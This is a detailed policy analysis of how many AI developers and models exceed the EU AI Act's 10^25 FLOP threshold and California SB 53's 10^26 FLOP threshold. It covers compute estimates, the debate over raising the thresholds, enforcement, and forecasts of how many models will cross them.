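| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Nemotron-4 340B | no |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Metabrain | no |
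| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Pangu Ultra | no |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Inflection-2 | no |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models. The total also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI leaves out fine-tuned versions but lists OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pretraining run as one model, so if OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, the two would count as one model. The number of developers is the same either way.

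Inflection is the most doubtful of the twelve. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and Inflection reported almost exactly that amount for Inflection-2. The company said Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised this to 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2. On a strict reading, eleven developers had crossed the threshold.

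Far fewer developers qualify if the threshold moves with the frontier. Grok 3 was the largest run on the list, so a model needs at least 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP to come within a factor of ten. Six models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI meet this threshold. Using Grok 4 instead raises it to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the same five developers still qualify, though Google is then exactly at the threshold.

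Google's place among these developers depends on Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a model from 2023, because Epoch AI has no compute estimates for Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro. The missing estimates shouldn't cast much doubt on that place, since Google DeepMind had around 420,000 H100e at the end of 2024, and a 90-day run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP needs about 4% of that.

Meta's place is less certain because Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training when Epoch AI compiled the list, and the estimate of its compute is preliminary. Meta's largest finished model on the list, Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the bar. Four developers had therefore completed a run above the bar, although Meta clearly had enough chips to be the fifth.

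The list's figure for GPT-4.5 looks too low. Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending assumed a number of chips and a run length that would give about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization, four times the listed figure. OpenAI is among the five developers under either estimate.

The count of five depends more on Grok 3 than on any of these. If xAI used a third of the estimated compute and the other figures on the list are right, the bar would drop to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and nine of the twelve developers would clear it, all except Aramco, Huawei and Inflection.

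### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

Developers of closed models rarely publish enough information to calculate training compute. For several of these models, Epoch AI estimates compute from scores on standard tests, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher.

To estimate the training compute of a model whose developer hasn't disclosed it, Epoch AI takes models whose compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score on each test. It then finds the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score on each curve and takes the median. Training methods improve over time, so a recent model can get a given score with less compute than an old one. Epoch AI therefore fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as o1, which get part of their performance from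 extra computation while answering.

Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known compute of one model or family at a time and estimating it from the scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven estimates were too high, and two of those wrongly put a model above the EU threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, and another model took 6.3 × 10^24 but was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. No estimate wrongly put a model below the threshold, so the method seems more likely to add a developer wrongly than to miss one, though seven tests are too few to be sure.

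Video generators have no standard tests, so Epoch AI compared them with Movie Gen, which Meta trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. It included OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 because people preferred Sora and Veo 2 to Movie Gen and both companies had more than enough compute. This evidence is weak, but OpenAI and Google would be on the list even without their video models.

An error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction would change which side of the threshold only a few developers fall on. The estimates for Anthropic's models come mostly from benchmark scores, but dividing the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 2.2 still leaves 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic has also said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI infers at least 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

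Mistral may not have crossed the threshold. The estimate for Mistral Large 2 relies partly on benchmark scores, and if it is 2.2 times too high, the true figure is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. The estimate for the original Mistral Large is based on the model's reported cost and is only 10% above the threshold. The estimates for Aramco, Huawei and Inflection are also within about 10% of it. The other eight developers look fairly likely to have crossed it.

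Developers could also join the list. Epoch AI found 22 more models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP, but it can't confidently rule out that they crossed it. They include two strong Chinese video generators, Kling and Seedance. Kling would add a new developer, Kuaishou, while Seedance belongs to ByteDance, which is already on the list. If all 22 were over the threshold, the number of models would rise from 33 to 55, but the number of developers would rise by less.

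Epoch AI reviewed every recent release from seven companies known to have enough hardware: ByteDance, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It found other developers mainly by looking for high scores on leaderboards, so it could have missed a company that used 10^25 FLOP to train a mediocre model. All of the seven except Microsoft have at least one model on the list. Anthropic, which wasn't one of the seven, has five.

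### Arrivals and departures since mid-2025

Epoch AI counted twelve developers, and nobody seems to have published a comparable list for late 2026. Adding the known Chinese newcomers, Moonshot and Meituan, brings the total to at least 14, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meituan's LongCat 2.0 both reached about 10^25 FLOP or more. DeepSeek would probably be the fifteenth if post-training compute is included, as it is under EU rules.

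The true number is probably higher. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Epoch AI had projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold, by the start of 2027. Most of these models probably come from companies that had already crossed 10^25, but Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft have the hardware to cross it too.

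The number of developers above the fixed 10^25 FLOP threshold has risen from 12 to 14 or 15, but the number at the moving frontier has stayed at five because none of the known newcomers has reached it. The count of five may be out of date, since there are hardly any public estimates for the closed models of 2026.

Inflection is the clearest case of a developer that crossed the threshold and then left frontier development. In March 2024, within weeks of Inflection-2.5's release, Microsoft hired two of the company's founders and most of its staff. Inflection then turned to selling AI tools to businesses. It still counts as a developer that has crossed the threshold, although it lost the team that trained its models.

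Aramco, the Saudi oil company, doesn't seem to have followed its Metabrain model with a larger one. It could probably afford to, but a single model barely over the threshold is weak evidence of a lasting programme. Nvidia and Huawei make AI chips and can clearly train at this scale again.

Departures like Inflection's barely reduce the number of companies that could cross the threshold today. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,300 H100s for 90 days, and renting them costs around $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. In a document online in March 2025, the European Commission put the cost of such a model at tens of millions of euros and said that "a handful of companies" developed them. Many companies that have never trained a large model could pay that. Finding people who know how to use the chips is harder, as Inflection's case suggests.

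### Which of these models the law reaches

The number of developers above the threshold is also larger than the number with duties under EU law, because the Act covers only models that a provider has put on the EU market. Releasing a model's weights for free can count as putting it on the market, and so can using the model internally to provide a service to EU customers. But a Chinese or Saudi company that serves only its home market does not have to notify.

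The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. This extension covers nearly every model on Epoch AI's list that was on sale in the EU. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, came out in July 2025, so xAI has the extra two years if it offered the model in the EU straight away.

OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cut-off, but the release date alone doesn't determine which deadline applies, because the Commission counts all versions from one pretraining run as a single model. If OpenAI built GPT-5 on a run whose earlier versions were already on sale, the 2027 deadline would apply. The Commission acknowledges that the transition period may still cover current releases, and that deciding whether a release is a new model may require technical details that aren't public.

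The EU amended the Act in 2026 and delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, still lists August 2025 for the general-purpose rules and August 2026 for the start of enforcement.

### The dispute over raising the threshold

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pressing for a higher figure by July 2025 to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September, but by April 2026 it hadn't committed to a change. Its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described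 the threshold in spring 2026 as "currently under review". No change seems to have followed by early December.

Epoch AI's list gives an idea of what a higher threshold would have done in mid-2025. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate, so each threshold gives a range:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models at or above it | Developers | Developers that drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 33 | 12 | none |
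| 2 × 10^25 | 16–24 | 8 | Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Nvidia |
| 3 × 10^25 | 12–20 | 6 | also ByteDance and Mistral |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6–14 | 5 | also Zhipu |

All eight models belong to OpenAI or Google, which appear in every row of the table, so these models don't affect the number of developers. Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold that covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have done that almost exactly. It would also have excluded Mistral, the only EU company on the list, which probably explains some of France's interest.

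In December 2023, the threshold was a fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run. To keep that ratio, the Commission would have had to raise the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, by mid-2025. Any fixed number would soon be too low again to maintain it.

The argument for raising the threshold is mostly about workload. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that a higher threshold would reduce the "large numbers of models" that a Commission spokesman said the current one catches, and would fit the EU's wider effort to simplify its digital rules. The firm also gives a reason to lower the threshold, which is that DeepSeek showed developers can build strong models with less compute.

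The two sides disagree about what the threshold is for. If the aim is to supervise the few leading developers, the threshold should rise with the largest runs, because a model trained with a fiftieth of the leader's compute is unlikely to be "among the most advanced". But a dangerous capability doesn't become safer when someone else trains a larger model, and as training methods improve, 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model every year. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would drop Kimi K3 from the automatic category, even though that model is far more capable than anything that existed when negotiators agreed the rule.

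The Commission could still designate a model like K3 individually, so a higher threshold is defensible if the Commission has enough staff to assess such models quickly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people, or three for each of the twelve developers. The presumption saves the unit work because the developer has to come forward and argue its case. Without it, the unit would have to find each model and show that it belonged in the category.

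### Enforcement and the missing list

Until August 2026, the Commission couldn't punish a provider that ignored the rules. Since 2 August, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Steptoe. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million.

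The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests but wouldn't name them. She also said that the safety questions hadn't gone to every provider, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. A public list of recipients would therefore be an incomplete count of developers above the threshold. More than 30 AI companies received separate questions about copyright, but the copyright rules apply to general-purpose models of any size.

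In September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman for the Commission said the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) reports this warning in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* and adds that the Commission declined to comment on which model versions are available in the EU.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would help identify which developers have crossed the threshold, but no official list seems to be available as of early December 2026. The notifications don't seem to be available either, and the article doesn't require the Commission to publish them.

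The list would be a better source than Epoch AI's for models on the EU market, because providers have to give the Commission information showing that their models meet the condition. Nobody would need to infer the models' compute from test scores. The list would still leave out companies that don't sell in the EU, and it could include models below 10^25 FLOP that the Commission had designated individually.

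## California's 10^26 FLOP threshold: how many companies it covers

California's law on frontier AI probably covers five companies as of December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The evidence is very strong for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and good for Google and Meta. Published counts range from two to eight companies, partly because developers rarely disclose their training compute.

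### Where the figure came from

The 10^26 threshold first appeared in President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. It required developers training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety tests to the federal government. It also required reports on any AI cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of 10^26 FLOP, and no model known at the time exceeded the threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, four weeks before xAI released Grok 3, which did exceed it.

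The Biden administration had used the figure again that month in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls. The framework mostly limited sales of AI chips abroad, but it also restricted exports of the weights (trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

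California first tried to put the threshold into state law with SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have calculated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. A 10^26 FLOP run costs about $140 million in 16-bit numbers but only about $70 million in 8-bit, so a developer could have crossed the compute threshold and still not been covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

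Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, and it replaced the earlier bill's test of model cost with a test of company revenue.

### The two tiers

The law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or "initiated the training of", a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

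Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model when releasing it, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The fines of up to $1 million per violation apply to large developers, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025).

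The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. A model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and the same amount of post-training would exceed the threshold, although it would appear well below it in a database that records only pretraining. The law doesn't discount low-precision arithmetic. Unlike the EU's guidelines, it doesn't specify whether to count the computation that generates synthetic training data, which could determine whether a model near the threshold is covered.

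A company that fine-tunes someone else's large model generally doesn't become a frontier developer, because the company itself must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. In the EU, by contrast, fine-tuning with a third of the original model's training compute can be enough to bring a company under the rules for model providers.

The affiliate rule matters for xAI because the revenue of the social network X is added to its own. A start-up controlled by a large company would also count as large from its first training run above the threshold.

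The revenue threshold was $100 million until shortly before the bill passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the final version, lists the increase to $500 million among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The same amendments created the lower tier, so a developer with little revenue still has some duties.

### New York's RAISE Act

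New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a different company test, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes as $100 million or more of spending on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that brought it much closer to California's law:

| | California's SB 53 | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as enacted |
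|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | revenue above $500 million | over $100 million spent on training compute | revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| In force | January 2026 | never | January 2027 |

The two laws should therefore cover nearly the same large developers. The earlier New York test would have been more likely to cover a well-funded newcomer. Reflection AI, the start-up that will rent xAI's hardware for $150 million a month, could spend $100 million on compute in three weeks but may be years away from $500 million in revenue.

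CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and those close to industry practice became law. The threshold could also return to federal policy. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a national framework that would codify state laws including SB 53 and RAISE, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

### Why the published counts disagree

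| Source | Date | Companies or models above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| An FAQ on a draft of SB 53 | 2025 | two companies, OpenAI and xAI |
| Epoch AI's list of large models | mid-2025 | two companies, Anthropic and xAI |
| Singer and Phillips-Robins | October 2025 | "only a few models", including OpenAI's and xAI's |
| Brookings | after SB 53 passed | five to eight companies, but no models |

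The FAQ and Epoch AI agree on how many companies crossed the threshold but not on which ones. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 below the threshold, although its own analysis of OpenAI's spending implies the model was well above it. Anthropic counts only because of the speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4. The FAQ counted only companies publicly known to have crossed the threshold. xAI was the only company that both sources could include with some confidence.

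The FAQ also used the draft's $100 million revenue test, but this probably made no difference. OpenAI's revenue was far above either figure, and xAI could count X's revenue as well as its own.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from when the estimates were made. Singer and Phillips-Robins expected other major laboratories to cross the threshold soon after October 2025, and the leading developers have added a lot of compute since then. The "initiated" clause also means that the legal count rises before any list of finished models does. A developer that starts a 10^26 FLOP run in March becomes a frontier developer in March, but outsiders may not be able to estimate the run's size until the model is released, if ever.

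GPT-4's training compute was already within a factor of five of California's 10^26 FLOP threshold in 2023, and Grok 3 would have crossed it even if it had used only a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI estimates. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is therefore wrong to claim that no current model meets the threshold because it is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs.

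Brookings' count of five to eight companies is about right, but it is also hard to reconcile with that claim. A large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer, so if every training run were hundreds of times too small, the law would cover no company, whatever its revenue. Brookings instead describes the law as applying to frontier models and, "in addition", to companies with over $500 million in revenue. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, so it seems to have listed the big AI companies without applying the compute test.

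### A count for late 2026

A company knows how much compute it has used, so its own compliance documents are better evidence than outside estimates. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework that it identified as its compliance framework for California's SB 53. xAI (2025) states that its framework, from the same month, complies with the law. OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May and identifies it as its framework under the law. A company the law doesn't cover would have little reason to do this, since a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework.

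Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the April announcement of its new framework, doesn't mention SB 53. But in the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* itself, Meta promises to give authorities summaries of the risks from internal use, which the law requires of large developers. Meta also promises a channel for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", wording that appears in SB 53's whistleblower protections. Meta's lawyers almost certainly consulted the law, which suggests that Meta either thinks it is covered or expects to be soon.

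The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that five companies published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Google had ample hardware to reach California's threshold, since a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken only 2% of the chips Google DeepMind used at the end of 2025.

| Company | Best evidence on training compute | Safety framework | Covered as a large developer? |
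|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3 and Grok 4, both over 4 × 10^26 FLOP | names SB 53 | certain |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, 0.6 to 2.6 × 10^26 | names SB 53 | certain |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | names SB 53 | certain |
| Google | ample chips, no recent estimate | updated by mid-2026 | probable |
| Meta | ample chips, an unfinished model at 5 × 10^25 | echoes SB 53's wording | probable |
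| Microsoft, Amazon | ample chips, no known run | published by December 2025 | doubtful |
| Nvidia | 1.8 × 10^25 | published by December 2025 | doubtful |
| ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 | none found | doubtful |

All nine had more than $500 million in revenue in 2025, so only the compute test is in question.

The frameworks from Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are weak evidence that the threshold covers them, because companies began publishing such documents voluntarily in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, including two much smaller developers, Cohere and Magic. Microsoft, Amazon and ByteDance could easily have started a training run above the threshold without announcing it.

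There are therefore at least three large developers, most likely five, and at most about nine on present evidence. The lower tier may be empty. Reflection AI is the most likely first member. It may have rented enough chips for a training run of this size, but it isn't known to have started one.

The same five developers are at the moving frontier, partly by coincidence of timing. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the moving threshold is half of California's. If the forum analyst's estimate for a larger 2026 model is right, the moving threshold is already slightly above California's. As the largest runs grow, California's fixed threshold will fall behind the frontier, as the EU's did.

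### What the revenue test does as training gets cheaper

A company with $500 million in revenue would have to spend 28% of it to rent the compute for a $140 million run. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, in line with the long-run trend in chips, the same run will cost about $38 million in five years, or 8% of that company's revenue. Rental prices rose in 2026, so the cost may fall more slowly. But many more companies will eventually be able to afford 10^26 FLOP, and which of them have the full set of duties will depend on the revenue test.

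Of the twelve developers that had crossed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, probably only Inflection, Mistral and Z.ai would fail the revenue test, with less than $500 million in revenue that year. The other nine include Aramco, an oil company, because the law counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI. Adding Moonshot, Meituan and DeepSeek brings the total to fifteen developers, about ten of which would pass. If all fifteen reached 10^26 FLOP, the number of large developers would rise from five to about ten, and the other five or so would be in the lower tier.

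The revenue test mainly exempts start-ups. It does little to limit growth in the number of companies covered, because thousands of companies earn more than $500 million a year. Under SB 1047's cost test, by contrast, more models of a given size would have automatically fallen outside the law as compute got cheaper and their cost dropped below $100 million.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general make the changes directly. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) predicts that the definitions will expand over time. But the compute threshold seems at least as likely to rise as training runs grow, which would narrow the definition, because the law calls for a definition that picks out models at the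 frontier.

The department also has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. Revenue is fairly easy to verify, especially for listed companies, but training compute is hard to verify, as the disagreement over GPT-4.5 shows.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Lawmakers could drop the compute threshold and instead regulate any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development. The final training run is a small part of a frontier developer's work, and it can use less compute than the run for the previous flagship model, as GPT-5's probably did. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover only its models above 10^26 FLOP, so an important model could fall outside the framework if the developer found a more efficient way to train it.

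Many of the risks also depend on how the company as a whole operates, including how well it protects its weights, what it lets its models do internally and whether employees can raise concerns. These practices don't depend on the size of one training run. SB 53 already regulates them at the company level, and uses the model mainly to decide which companies to cover.

A threshold of $1 billion a year in R&D spending would probably cover the same five companies today, and perhaps also Microsoft, Amazon and a few large Chinese firms. Anthropic spent four times that on training compute alone in 2025, while Z.ai and MiniMax would be far below the threshold. It wouldn't cover more companies just because 10^26 FLOP became cheap, but it would need adjusting as budgets grew.

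The main objection to a spending test is that a small company can build a dangerous model by copying methods that the leading companies spent billions to discover. The test would miss that company until it was rich enough to meet the test. The legislature acknowledged this problem in the findings of SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation.

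A compute threshold has much the same weakness. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that SB 53 misses DeepSeek's models, which US government testers found far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, advised lawmakers to make it possible to update the threshold numbers and to replace the metrics altogether.

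SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies that meet both tests, so a start-up with a very large model has light duties, and a rich company with a dangerous model below 10^26 FLOP may have none. Covering any developer that met either test would close both gaps but would also bring in more companies, including some with harmless models. If the state wants to follow the leading developers and still notice newcomers like Reflection AI, a spending test for the full duties combined with a compute test for newcomers looks better.

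## Two forecasts of how many models will cross the thresholds

In spring 2025, two groups forecast how many AI models would exceed 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning expected 24 by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Public estimates in late 2026 put only about five models above that level, but developers disclose too little for this to show that the forecasts were wrong. Because one developer can release many models, the number of companies with a model above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028 is more likely to be between 13 and 29 than 81.

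### How Kumar and Manning's forecast works

Kumar and Manning first forecast the total amount of compute and then work out how many models it could train. They start with the growth of all AI computing, for both training and use. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 implies growth of 3.4-fold a year, because he expects the stock of compute to grow 2.25-fold and the share of it used for AI to grow 1.5-fold. The training compute of released models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective, and get a median of 4.1-fold.

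Next, they assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, serving users and other work. Dean expected training's share to fall to 20% by the end of 2027, but they considered that too aggressive for a main forecast.

The largest model share then determines the size of the biggest run. Kumar and Manning draw this share at random from a range of 5% to 50%, with a median of about 16%.

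Finally, they divide the compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, models ten times larger received about ten times as much compute in total. About 90% of each year's training compute therefore goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, 9% to the next factor of ten down, and 0.9% to the one below that. They draw models at random from each of these bands until its compute runs out, and count how many exceed each threshold. Repeating the whole procedure 1,000 times gives these medians and 90% intervals:

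| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, total so far | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP, total so far | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP, total so far | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

### A simplified 2026

The forecast is easier to follow with fixed values in place of the random ones. Released models used 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. Growth of 4.1-fold a year for three years multiplies that by 69, to 9.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. The 40% share has no effect here because it stays constant.

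If the largest run takes 16% of total compute, it uses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The top band covers models from a tenth of that size to the full size, and accounts for 90% of total compute, or 8.4 × 10^27 FLOP. If these models are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, they average 39% of the largest, or 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the band contains about 14 models.

The next band has a tenth as much compute and its models are a tenth as large, so it also contains about 14 models. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP falls just inside this second band, and two or three of the band's models exceed it. Together with the 14 in the top band, about 17 new models exceed 10^26 FLOP in 2026.

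The same arithmetic comes very close to the published forecast for every year. The published columns show how much Kumar and Manning's median total rises during the year:

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^26, simplified | Published | New models above 10^25, simplified | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 8 | 7 | 22 | 22 |
| 2026 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 17 | 17 | 31 | 32 |
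| 2027 | 4.6 × 10^27 | 24 | 23 | 38 | 40 |
| 2028 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 33 | 34 | 47 | 48 |

### Why one count climbs and the other stays flat

Every band holds the same number of models. As the largest run grows, more bands lie above a fixed threshold, so more models cross it each year. Only the top band lies above a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run, so the count for that threshold stays at about 14.

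The growth of compute has no effect on that count. Doubling the total also doubles the size of the largest run and of the models near it, so the same number fit. Only the largest model share matters:

models within a factor of ten = 2.3 ÷ largest model share

(The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10.) A share of 5% gives 46 models, 16% gives 14, and 50% gives 5. Kumar and Manning found the same pattern in a toy example, where each band held 56 models when the share was 5% and 5 when it was 50%. Their counts are slightly higher because they assumed a smaller average model.

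The forecast has to be flat because they draw the share from the same range every year from 2025 to 2028. Its width also comes from this assumption. About 90% of their draws should fall between 6.8% and 37%, which the formula converts to 6 to 34 models, close to the published range of 6 to 35. The forecast therefore shows what would happen if compute stayed about as concentrated as it has been, and isn't evidence that the number of models near the frontier will hold steady.

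The historical counts weren't flat either, ranging from 7 to 19 a year between 2020 and 2023.

The forecasts for fixed thresholds have a firmer basis because they depend on growth that is likely to continue in some form. They also don't change much with the exact growth rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in the computing power of newly sold chips at 2.5-fold a year. If all AI compute grew at that rate after 2025 and training's share still fell to 30% in 2027, the simplified method would give 63 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 instead of 82. Halving the largest model share to 8% would have a bigger effect, raising the total to about 130.

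### Epoch AI's six inputs

Epoch AI starts with the largest run instead of the total. It calculates the size of that run from the cost of the hardware, the performance each dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. The forecast also uses the number of notable models released each year, how their sizes have compared since 2010 with the largest run, and the number of models near the largest run, meaning those with more than a tenth of its compute.

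Epoch AI adjusts the historical spread of sizes until the chosen number of models falls near the top. It then draws each year's models from that distribution and counts those above the threshold. Three of the inputs vary between scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
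| Models near the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP, by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The third row is an assumption about how concentrated frontier training will be. In the conservative scenario, only one or two developers keep paying for the largest runs, so only three models come near the record each year. In the median scenario, the number of such models keeps growing at its historical rate of 11% a year. In the aggressive scenario, 18% of all notable models are near the frontier, which requires large training budgets at many companies.

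Under the formula from Kumar and Manning's method, three models correspond to a largest model share of 77%, eleven to 21%, and 56 to 4%. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that total training compute in its median scenario is about five times that of the largest run, or a share of about 20%.

The number of models near the frontier is therefore an input to Epoch AI's forecast, while Kumar and Manning derive it from an assumed share. Neither forecast is evidence of whether frontier training will become more concentrated. Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff for predictions and chose values that roughly matched their average, but those predictions are informed judgement rather than independent evidence.

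Epoch AI also found that this input strongly affects the early count of models above 10^26 FLOP but hardly affects the count by 2030. By then the largest runs are far above 10^26 and most models over the threshold are well behind the leaders, so a count of 200 models could be compatible with either two or twenty developers at the frontier.

The aggressive scenario is hard to believe because training all its models would take about 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, while central projections for all AI data centres are about 100. Epoch AI had already halved the scenario's spending on the largest cluster from $2 trillion because the original version needed even more power. It calls the revised scenario plausible but unlikely. The median scenario would need about 50 gigawatts, which is much easier to believe.

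### How the two forecasts differ

The forecasts agree fairly well for the first two years and then separate:

| Models above 10^26 FLOP | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI, median scenario |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | 30 |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | not given |
| End of 2029 | not given | over 200 |

Extending Kumar and Manning's method by a year would give about 120 models at the end of 2029, half of Epoch AI's figure. The main reason is probably that Epoch AI expects the number of notable models to grow by 18% a year, while Kumar and Manning's bands always contain the same number of models. Kumar and Manning give 90% intervals, whereas Epoch AI describes its outer scenarios as plausible extremes without attaching a probability to them.

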